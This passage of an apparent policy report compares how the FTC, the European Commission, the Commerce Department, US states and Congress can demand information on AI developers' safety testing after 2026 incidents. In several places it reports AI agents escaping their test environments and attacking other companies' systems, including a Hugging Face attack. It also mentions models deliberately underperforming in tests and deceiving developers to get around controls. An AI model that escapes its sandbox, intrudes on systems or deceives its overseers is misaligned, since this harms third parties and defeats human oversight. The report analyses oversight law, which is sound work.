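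The demands did not need OMB clearance because the Paperwork Reduction Act exempts investigations of specific companies, though not general investigations of a whole industry. If the FTC now sent the same questions to a dozen AI companies, a recipient could cite the official's phrase "industry-wide" to argue that the agency should have applied for clearance.

### Why false claims are easier to prosecute than poor safety

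The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone was harmed. If a developer advertises that outside experts tested its model for four weeks, but its records show that they had only four days, the FTC can prove most of its case by comparing the advertisement with the records.

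If the developer gave its evaluators four days and made no claim about it, the FTC would have to argue that the practice was unfair. It must then prove that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the injury outweighs the benefits to consumers or competition. Each of these is difficult to prove for the incidents of 2026. The agents that escaped their tests broke into other companies' systems and tried to use government websites, so the FTC would have to trace the damage to consumers, for instance through stolen customer data. It would also have to show that better testing would have prevented the damage.

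Ferguson has argued for a strict reading of unfairness. In 2024 he opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that the agency needed proof of substantial injury and could not punish a developer just because others might misuse a general-purpose tool. Under his leadership the FTC cancelled the settlement order by the end of 2025, Zweifel-Keegan writes. The agency would now find it awkward to claim that a model is unfair because of what it might do. The Hugging Face attack is a stronger basis for a case, since it happened and OpenAI's own agents carried it out.

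The FTC has some power to act against poor safety. The agency has long taken action against companies that fail to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed it to sue the hotel chain Wyndham for weak security after hackers had stolen guests' card details. A carelessly run test environment resembles a carelessly run hotel network in some ways. But in 2018 another appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required "reasonable" security without specifying what the company had to do. An order to test AI models "reasonably" could fail for the same reason. A 6(b) study would help because staff could learn what careful developers do and use that to write a specific order.

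Prosecuting false claims gives developers a reason to publish vague safety promises, or none, because detailed promises are easier for the FTC to check. Claims qualified by phrases such as OpenAI's "where possible and relevant" are already hard to disprove. Zweifel-Keegan expects that the FTC could enforce the otherwise voluntary commitments that leading developers made at the White House in September. That would help only if the commitments are precise enough that a developer could break them. This approach is hardest to apply to internal deployment, since a company may tell consumers nothing about a model that it never sells.

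### Choosing between a study and a demand

A 6(b) order is better suited than a civil investigative demand to studying shared practices. It can cover lawful conduct, including internal deployment. The FTC asks all recipients the same questions about the same period and can then publish a comparison. The agency uses a civil investigative demand to collect evidence about a possible violation, which it keeps confidential during the investigation. If it closes the case without a lawsuit or settlement, the public may learn nothing about how the companies test their models.

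A civil investigative demand is better than a 6(b) order for finding out what happened in a particular case. The FTC can question an engineer under oath about why nobody noticed an open internet connection, whereas a 6(b) report consists of written answers that lawyers have edited. The FTC can also more easily use a demand to get information from organizations other than the developers. METR, for example, might dispute a 6(b) order because it is a non-profit and the FTC Act defines a corporation as a body that works for profit. It would have a weaker argument against a demand, which the FTC can send to any legal entity.

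A study could have revealed that AI developers shared the supplier of the faulty test environment, Irregular, and investigative demands to Irregular and its customers could then have established who knew about the fault, and when. National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders* describes studies as typically leading to investigations and lawsuits. The FTC has instead started with the investigation, so OpenAI and Anthropic would now answer any study with a possible lawsuit in mind. Google and Meta, which are not known to have received demands for documents, might answer more freely, though they also know about the investigation.

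The same people may also handle both studies and investigations. The FTC (2026) lists its Bureau of Consumer Protection as one of the two offices behind the new pricing study, and that bureau also issues civil investigative demands to find unfair or deceptive practices. A promise that a study has no law-enforcement purpose covers only the FTC's reason for asking and doesn't guarantee that the agency will ignore a violation it finds.

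### The objection that the White House directs the agency

Ferguson co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created in October 2026 to coordinate the government's work on AI. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the group seems aimed more at US industry leadership than at regulation. Critics can therefore object that the FTC's questions may serve the president's interests, by punishing companies he dislikes or sparing those he favours.

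Some evidence supports the objection. Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025, and two Republicans are now the only members of a Commission designed for five, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. No Democratic commissioner remains to write a dissent. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny, and the FTC demanded its executives' testimony on the day the company pitched its shares. The FTC has also adopted the White House's term "Super Intelligence" for ordinary AI systems in its pricing orders, which concern airline tickets and taxi fares.

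In September, before the demands went out, Ferguson also said publicly that the records showed the agents following instructions rather than acting on their own. He may be right, but a company under investigation could reasonably ask whether he had already made up his mind.

In the investigation's defence, the FTC opened it in the summer, before the Super Intelligence Force existed. OpenAI received a demand about as long as Anthropic's, and, if the spokesperson is correct, people at other companies have also had to testify. The FTC also can't impose a penalty based only on its own account of the facts, because a company can contest the case in court. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress and their subpoena powers from January 2027. They could then question Ferguson about how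 the FTC chose its targets.

These replies make it unlikely that the White House invented the investigation, but they don't rule out White House influence since then. The courts are slow to protect a company that is trying to sell shares, because a public demand does its damage immediately. Anthropic's warning is not independent evidence of bias, since companies list every conceivable risk in such filings.

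A 6(b) study is easier to defend against suspicions of unequal treatment than a series of demands. If the FTC explained how it chose the recipients, sent them all the same questions and published the results, outsiders could see whether it had treated one company differently. But including more developers to show fairness makes the FTC more likely to reach the ten-company threshold and need permission from OMB, whose director answers to the president.

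## Requests for information under the EU AI Act

The European Commission can rely on the EU's AI Act, a law that covers AI models directly, whereas the FTC has to fit questions about AI testing into laws that Congress wrote for commerce in general. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models, the adaptable kind behind chatbots and agents, to document how they test those models. The Commission can demand the documents and fine a developer that withholds them. Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

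A 6(b) order can cover any business practice, but the European Commission may generally ask only for what it needs to check whether a developer follows the Act. The Act's testing duties are broad, so this limit excludes few questions about a released model. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies while a developer is still testing a model, the stage at which the agents escaped in 2026.

### Article 91, clause by clause

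Clause 1 of the European Commission's *Article 91*, the official online version of the provision, lets the Commission ask for the documentation that the Act already requires a developer to draw up, and for "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The additional information can include things the developer never had to write down, such as how many working days each external evaluator had with the model. The main limit is that this information must be "necessary". The Commission can ask about an evaluator's deadline because it affects how good the evaluation was, but a developer's advertising budget has no obvious connection to any duty in the Act.

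Only the "provider" of a model, usually its developer, has to answer a request under Article 91. Irregular, the firm that ran the faulty test environment, tests other companies' models, so the Commission can't use Article 91 to question it about that work. The Commission can ask Irregular's customers for their contracts and correspondence with the firm, but it then gets only the customers' account.

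Clause 2 lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it sends a request. Officials can use the dialogue to learn which records exist and what the company calls them. The dialogue is optional, so a developer can't reject a request on the grounds that none took place. Developers still have a reason to talk to the Office. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent its copyright questions to companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance.

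Clause 3 allows requests for information that don't have to serve a compliance check. These requests support the work of the scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel advises the AI Office on systemic risks, model classification and evaluation methods. If the panel needs information for this work, it can send the Commission a reasoned request, and the Commission may then request the information from a developer. The information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks.

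This part of Article 91 comes closest to a 6(b) study. The panel could, for example, want to know how ten developers detect a model that deliberately underperforms in tests, so that the AI Office can improve its own methods. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that the AI Office followed the panel's advice when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. However, clause 3 requires a formal request from the panel, not just general advice, and the Commission has not announced such a request.

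Under clause 4, a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company can object to questions that don't fit the stated purpose. The Act sets no standard deadline, so the Commission chooses one, and may extend it if the company gives reasons before the deadline passes. The Commission treats a file that won't open or contains a virus as never received, but must warn the sender and allow time to fix it.

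Clause 5 of Article 91 requires the developer or its representative to supply the information. Developers from outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative there, which gives the Commission a contact within the EU. Lawyers may submit the answers, but the company remains fully responsible for them. Article 91 doesn't require a company official to swear to the answers, whereas the FTC does in a 6(b) study.

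### The duties behind the questions

Article 53 applies to every developer of a general-purpose model. The developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. It must also provide information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to provide the technical documentation or the information for those companies unless the model carries systemic risk.

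Article 55 adds duties for developers of systemic-risk models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the AI Office of such a model, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*. It must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks the Commission has in mind, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

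Neither article specifies how much testing is enough or how long an evaluator needs. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, gives more detail in its safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

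Signatories must write a model report for each systemic-risk model and give it to the AI Office by the time they release the model in the EU. A developer acting in good faith can be up to 15 working days late if it sends an interim version. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In the report, the company must also give its reasons for going ahead, state the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and explain how it made the decision, including whether outsiders contributed.

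System cards leave out most of this last part. If signatories keep their promises, the AI Office already has a written account of each release decision they have made since joining the Code, and could compare these accounts without sending any requests. It would still need to use Article 91 to get the evidence behind these accounts, such as meeting notes or complete test transcripts, and to get information from developers that never signed.

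The Code also requires external evaluation, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been externally evaluated, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. A developer that skipped external evaluation may therefore still be following the rules, so the AI Office has to ask which exception it used and on what evidence. The Code gives at least twenty working days as an example of the time evaluators need for most risks and methods. If an evaluator had only four days, the developer would have to explain why that was enough.

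The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring may never have to report anything.

Developers that haven't signed the Code of Practice have the same duties under the Act but must show in another way that they meet them. The Commission warned in its guidelines of July 2025 that these developers could expect more requests for information, since the AI Office would know less about their methods. Meta hasn't signed and OpenAI has, so Meta may have to answer more questions about the same practice, which would make their answers harder to compare.

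### Which failures can lead to a fine

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million. The daily penalty for ignoring a 6(b) order is far smaller. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* mentions fines of up to 7%, but that maximum applies to banned uses of AI, not to the duties of model developers.

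| What the developer does | Can the Commission fine it? |
|---|---|
| Breaks a duty in Article 53 or 55 | Yes |
| Leaves a request under Article 91 unanswered | Yes, though the label "simple request" gives it an argument |
| Gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | Yes |
| Refuses access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate | Yes |
| Fails to take a corrective measure that the Commission requested | Yes |
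| Declines a structured dialogue | No |
| Departs from the Code of Practice | No, if it meets the Act's duties in another way |

The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. If a developer reports three incidents because its monitoring missed a fourth, its answer is incomplete, but the Commission can fine it only if it was negligent in missing the fourth. A developer that truthfully answers that it deleted the requested test transcripts has given a complete answer, though it may still have broken Article 53 if its technical documentation should have covered those tests.

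Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its August letters "Simple request for information". In EU competition cases, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers incorrectly. The Commission has to issue a formal decision to compel an answer. Mondaq describes the same two levels for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model.

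Article 91 doesn't have these two levels. The developer "shall supply" what the Commission requests, and Article 101 makes failure to comply punishable. Mondaq describes requests for information as legally binding. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that, before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the requests would become mandatory in August 2026.

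A company that refused to answer could still point to the label. It could add that clause 4, like the rules for simple requests under competition law, requires a warning about fines for bad answers but not about fines for silence. It might then claim that it honestly believed answering was voluntary. This argument is weak for a large developer with specialist lawyers, and the AI Office could prevent it by stating in the letter that an answer is compulsory. The label may matter more for a company that wants to challenge a request in court, since EU judges treat a letter differently from a formal decision. No one has tested any of this yet, because all the companies replied.

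### The first requests

Commission officials knew about the summer's incidents before they could enforce the Act. On 31 July they told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed them before disclosing the incidents publicly, and left open whether they would "follow up more formally", The Indian Express reported.

Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Borak (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. A Commission spokesman told her that more than thirty companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them.

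That number combines two groups. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen said on 9 October that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety, and about twenty on copyright and training data. Mondaq puts the copyright group alone at more than thirty, but Virkkunen's figures fit the Commission's total better. The comparison of safety practices therefore covers about ten developers, close to the number in an FTC study.

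Virkkunen also confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China. The Commission had not named any company until then, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* noted. She didn't say whether the Chinese companies had received the safety questions, the copyright questions or both. This matters because several Chinese developers publish almost nothing about how they test for dangerous capabilities.

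On the same day, the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of their models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. In her opening remarks, Virkkunen said that the safety questions covered three topics. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the first was security, including whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen named the other two as external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The additional questions for systemic-risk models concerned Article 55, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU.

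The AI Office sent instructions on how external evaluation should work along with its questions because, Virkkunen explained, advanced models are increasingly hard to evaluate. This guidance makes the answers easier to compare if all the developers then use "external evaluation" in the same sense. Developers can also infer from it what the AI Office hopes to read. A company whose evaluators had only a few days may describe their work in the language of the guidance, and officials would need the contract and the dates to distinguish it from an evaluation that followed the guidance.

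The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their own incidents are separate from this general round, though press reports have often confused the two. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Punto Informatico wrote that Virkkunen had confirmed the investigation in a speech in Dublin, but Constantin notes that she didn't name either company there. At that point, the Commission had sent requests but had not opened formal proceedings.

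The date of the follow-up is also unclear. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission contacted both companies in October to ask for details of the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Diário de Notícias dated the further questions to 6 November. Both dates could be right if there were two rounds of questions, and an ECO headline saying that Brussels was questioning the companies "again" supports that.

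In December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing both companies' replies.

### How a general round becomes a case

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the procedure for fining a developer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it entered into force on 10 August 2026. The first requests for information followed two weeks later.

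The Commission may use all its investigative powers before it opens proceedings. It can send the same questions to several developers, compare the answers and follow up with any whose answers raise concerns, without accusing anyone. If the answers aren't enough, it can demand access to a model and test it. Opening proceedings means the Commission is considering a fine against a particular developer. The implementing regulation sets no minimum level of evidence for opening proceedings.

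The Commission can order interim measures, even before proceedings begin, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, which means that the evidence points to one at first sight. The measures can include keeping a model off the EU market. For example, the Commission could stop a release if the model had escaped from its test environment and the developer's answers showed that nobody had fixed that environment. Doing so on the basis of a questionnaire would be drastic, and the developer would almost certainly challenge it in court.

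If the case goes ahead, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer can then see the evidence against it and has at least 21 days to reply. Its reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence, and the Commission can disregard anything that arrives late. After that, the Commission may impose a fine or close the case. If the developer promises improvements, the Commission can also make those promises legally binding.

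The Commission may reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its binding commitments, if the model's risks change significantly, or if the decision to close rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, for example because the developer hid a failed test.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Investigative steps such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue restart the period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time taken by court proceedings. For example, if a developer's failing ended on 1 September 2026, the Commission would have until September 2031. A request about that failing on 6 November 2026 would extend the deadline to November 2031, and later requests could extend it to September 2036. A general questionnaire is less certain to restart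 the period, because the step has to concern the conduct in question.

A more immediate problem is that the Hugging Face attack took place in July 2026, shortly before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August. Soares quotes a statement from the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, calling this "an uncomfortable coincidence". OpenAI could argue that EU law doesn't allow a penalty for conduct that predates it. The Commission could reply that the duties already applied in July, or look for failings that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that nobody updated. A false answer to one of the Commission's requests wouldn't raise this problem, because every request came after that date.

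Even with a clear legal basis, the Commission might hesitate. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* puts the AI Office's staff at around 125. Pisonero Hernández gives 140, including 40 who work on AI safety and have to read the answers to the safety questions on top of their other work. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen relations with Washington. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years".

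### The dispute over the research exemption

Under Article 2(8), the Act doesn't apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. This exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

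Punto Informatico and Constantin report that some lawyers conclude the Act applies only to models already on the market. On this reading, an escape during pre-release testing breaches no duty under the Act, however much damage it does. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agree that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". They were criticising the Commission for shelving a law on AI liability, so a gap in the Act helps their case, but Benifei has no reason to want the Act weaker than it is.

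The Commission rejects this reading, although its officials have explained their position in two ways. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Act applies "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. Punto Informatico reported that an unnamed official told journalists the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. Both versions require an effect in the EU, which is why the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches had affected organisations there.

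Article 2(8) does not appear to contain this rule, since it makes no exception for models that escape. The closest wording is the sentence on testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system outside the laboratory to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A developer that meant to keep its model in a sealed environment was not running that kind of trial.

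Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. The Act's preamble mentions measures along the model's entire lifecycle, which begins with the main training run under the Commission's guidelines. Signatories to the Code of Practice promise to assess risks before and after release. Bloomberg's sources apply this argument to the incidents, which they believe could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

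The weakness of this argument is that Article 2(8) determines when the Act applies, and a developer has no duty under Article 55 to assess a model until the Act applies to it. The mention of development could mean only that a developer must have dealt with these risks by the time of release. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, reads the Act in roughly this way, telling AFP that developers have to address safety risks by the time a model reaches the market.

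Much therefore depends on which model escaped and whether it was already on the EU market at the time. The exemption covers only activity before a model reaches the market, so it doesn't apply if the developer was testing a model that Europeans could already use. In that case, Article 55 applies in full, including to further tests. If the model was an unreleased prototype, the developer has the stronger case. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic which models had caused the incidents, and their answers could settle this point before any argument about lifecycles.

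The exemption also limits fines more than it limits requests for information. Once a model is on the market, Article 53 requires the developer to document how it tested the model, and that testing mostly took place before release. The Commission can therefore ask about a prototype's escape if the prototype became a released model, even if it could not fine the developer for the escape itself. A developer that left the escape out of its answer could be fined for giving incomplete information.

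The Act applies less clearly to models that a developer uses only internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that a model can fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it to the public. The Act's preamble exempts models used for purely internal processes, unless they are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights, but it also says that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties. A preamble can help a court interpret the law but can't create a duty by itself. The Commission would have a stronger case for applying the Act to a model that powers a product sold in Europe, or that the developer's staff use in an EU office, than to one that only engineers in San Francisco can use.

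*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in September legal experts were still questioning how far the Commission's powers extend. Only the EU's courts can give a binding answer. The question would probably reach them if the Commission fined a developer over a test, or if a developer refused to answer questions about a model it had never released.

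## Reporting laws, proposed powers and legislative inquiries outside the EU

The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents and lets the Commission ask them for more information. Most other governments have only one of these tools, or neither. A reporting duty gives officials facts they did not know to ask about, because developers must file on set dates or after specified events. But legislators define those events in advance, so a developer does not have to report an incident that falls just outside the definition. Officials with the power to request information can ask about anything unexpected, provided they hear about it.

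Suppose a law requires developers to file their test results every quarter. An official who reads that a model passed every test can't find out how long the testers had unless the law also allows follow-up questions. If the law instead allows questions but doesn't require regular filings, an official might send a questionnaire in May and miss a model that a company's staff start using in June.

### The Commerce Department's survey of developers

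In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from AI developers under the Defense Production Act, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). Congress passed the Act in 1950 so that presidents could steer industry towards national defence. It includes a power to order assessments of the country's industrial base, according to The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act*. Section 705 makes these assessments compulsory. The government can obtain information by regulation or subpoena, and anyone who wilfully refuses to answer risks up to a year in prison.

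The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Their developers had to report on training, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-team (adversarial) tests. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to compel such reports. This was a compulsory cross-developer inquiry into AI testing, more than two years before the Commission's. The public learned almost nothing from it, because the Defense Production Act restricts the publication of confidential answers.

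In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the industrial surveys, proposed a permanent version. Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter if they had trained a model above the threshold or planned to do so within six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The proposed rule also covered owners of very large computing clusters (at least 10²⁰ operations per second). After each notification, BIS would have sent questions that the company had to answer, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Companies would have had thirty days to answer and seven days for any clarification. The answers would have covered development work, cybersecurity and red-team results, according to WorldECR's *Commerce proposes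 new rules to monitor advanced AI capabilities* (2024).

Under this design, officials would have learned from the standing duty to report whom to question and when. With six months' notice of a training run, BIS could have asked about testing before the company's own staff began to use the model. It could also have changed its questions as models changed, without writing a new rule. The main weakness was the threshold, because a developer can make a model more capable after its main training run, or train a dangerous specialised model with less computing power. According to Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, the rule also applied only to "U.S. persons and U.S. entities", so DeepSeek and Mistral would probably have had nothing to file.

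President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never finalised the rule.

### Whether the survey power survives

The revocation cancelled an instruction to use the Defense Production Act but did not change the Act, so a president could give the same instruction again without asking Congress.

The expiry date is a bigger threat. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it, and it did lapse from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). An earlier edition (2025) lists four sections that never expire, which do not include the survey power.

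The survey power nevertheless appears to have remained in force after that date. On 22 October Trump used the Act to offer financial incentives for oil production, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. The provisions he used are also not on the list of permanent sections, so Congress had presumably renewed them along with the other temporary sections. The renewal most likely came in a stopgap budget law that Trump signed on 2 September. That law extended various expiring authorities to 11 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. If it did renew the Act, the survey power will expire on that date unless Congress extends it again.

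A developer could also argue that the Act is about supplying the armed forces and doesn't cover general AI safety. This argument is weaker for questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons than for questions about how a chatbot treats teenagers. No court ruled on the argument before Trump revoked the order.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws on the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027. New York's governor had the RAISE Act amended to bring it close to SB 53, but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

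| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the most duties | Training above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Main public document | Safety framework | Safety framework |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline for an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
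| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

California also requires developers to publish a report when they release a model, including the extent to which external evaluators were involved. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

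These summaries cover developers' internal use of their models, the stage about which system cards provide the least information. If several developers file them, officials can compare how each one assesses the models its own staff use. But each company decides what goes into its summary, and SB 53 does not give the office power to demand the full assessment behind it. Starting in 2027, the office must publish an annual report on incidents that aggregates the information and omits the companies' names.

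California's definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify on either ground, since nobody was hurt and the attack began in a test of the model's hacking skills. An official with the power to make inquiries could send questions without first settling whether the attack qualified.

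New York's office can make rules to carry out the law, so it may have more freedom than California's to specify what developers file. In both states, the attorney general enforces the law and can subpoena records in an investigation. If a filing looks implausible, the developer may therefore have to give the supporting documents to the attorney general, but not to the office that received the filing.

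Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* described Illinois's SB 315 as relatively strong and reported that Anthropic supports it. OpenAI has urged Congress to build on the state laws, including SB 315. The lawmakers behind all three laws have also asked leading developers for an independently verified agreement to slow down, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* from Senator Wiener's office. The agreement would be voluntary. Developers can also challenge state disclosure laws on free-speech grounds.

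### State attorneys general

Every US state has an attorney general who enforces its consumer protection law and can usually demand documents much as the FTC can. These officials often work together. In November 2021 a group of them announced an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people, and in October 2023 dozens of states sued its owner, Meta.

A coalition of state attorneys general could question more developers than the FTC can easily reach, because the Paperwork Reduction Act binds only federal agencies. The states could send identical questions to twenty companies without White House approval. Each attorney general would still have to tie the questions to state law, for example to a false claim made to the state's residents. The companies could contest the demands in several courts at once.

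So far the best-known joint actions on AI have been letters. In December 2025 more than forty attorneys general wrote to thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. They asked the companies to let independent evaluators test models before release and publish the findings without the company's approval. A company could decline without penalty, but the same officials could open an investigation.

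### Bills before Congress

No US federal law gives officials a right to see a model before its release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that a package Senator Mark Warner presented in July 2026 would create the first such right. Several rival proposals followed.

| Proposal | Who would receive the information | What developers would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
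| Secure A.I. Development Act (July) | National Security Agency | Model weights and technical details 21 days before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Department of Homeland Security | Incident reports within 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | The public and independent reviewers | Risk plans, incident reports and access for outside review |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks (September) | Commerce secretary | Proof of reasonable precautions, and products for auditors to test |
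| AI Risk Management and Security Act (September) | New safety board in the Commerce Department | Model access 45 days before release, and incident reports within 30 days |

Senator Brian Schatz sponsors two separate Senate bills that appeared in the same week of September. On 24 September he, Chris Coons, Katie Britt and James Lankford presented a bipartisan transparency bill. It would have the FTC enforce disclosure duties for certain AI companies, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. The other bill, sponsored by Democrats Warner, Schatz and Andy Kim, includes the safety board. *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*, from PYMNTS, identifies that bill as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act.

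*Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (Bennett and Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the board would set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have 72 hours instead of 30 days to report an incident that posed an imminent threat to national security. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, blocked it. He said that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that he preferred a role for "independent judges".

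The board could run its own tests with 45 days of access, but it would need a right to see the developer's records to learn how the developer had tested the model or who had objected to the release.

According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, Warner's July bill would require developers to hand over model weights, not just provide access, and to pay at least $100,000 for each day a model stayed available in breach of the rule. An inquiry into testing would hardly need the weights. The bill's scope is more flexible than the BIS rule's. The text that Senator Warner's office (2026) published defines a frontier model by how well it performs, or could perform after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. A cheaply trained but dangerous model would therefore qualify, although officials would have to know what a model can do before they could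 tell whether the law covers it.

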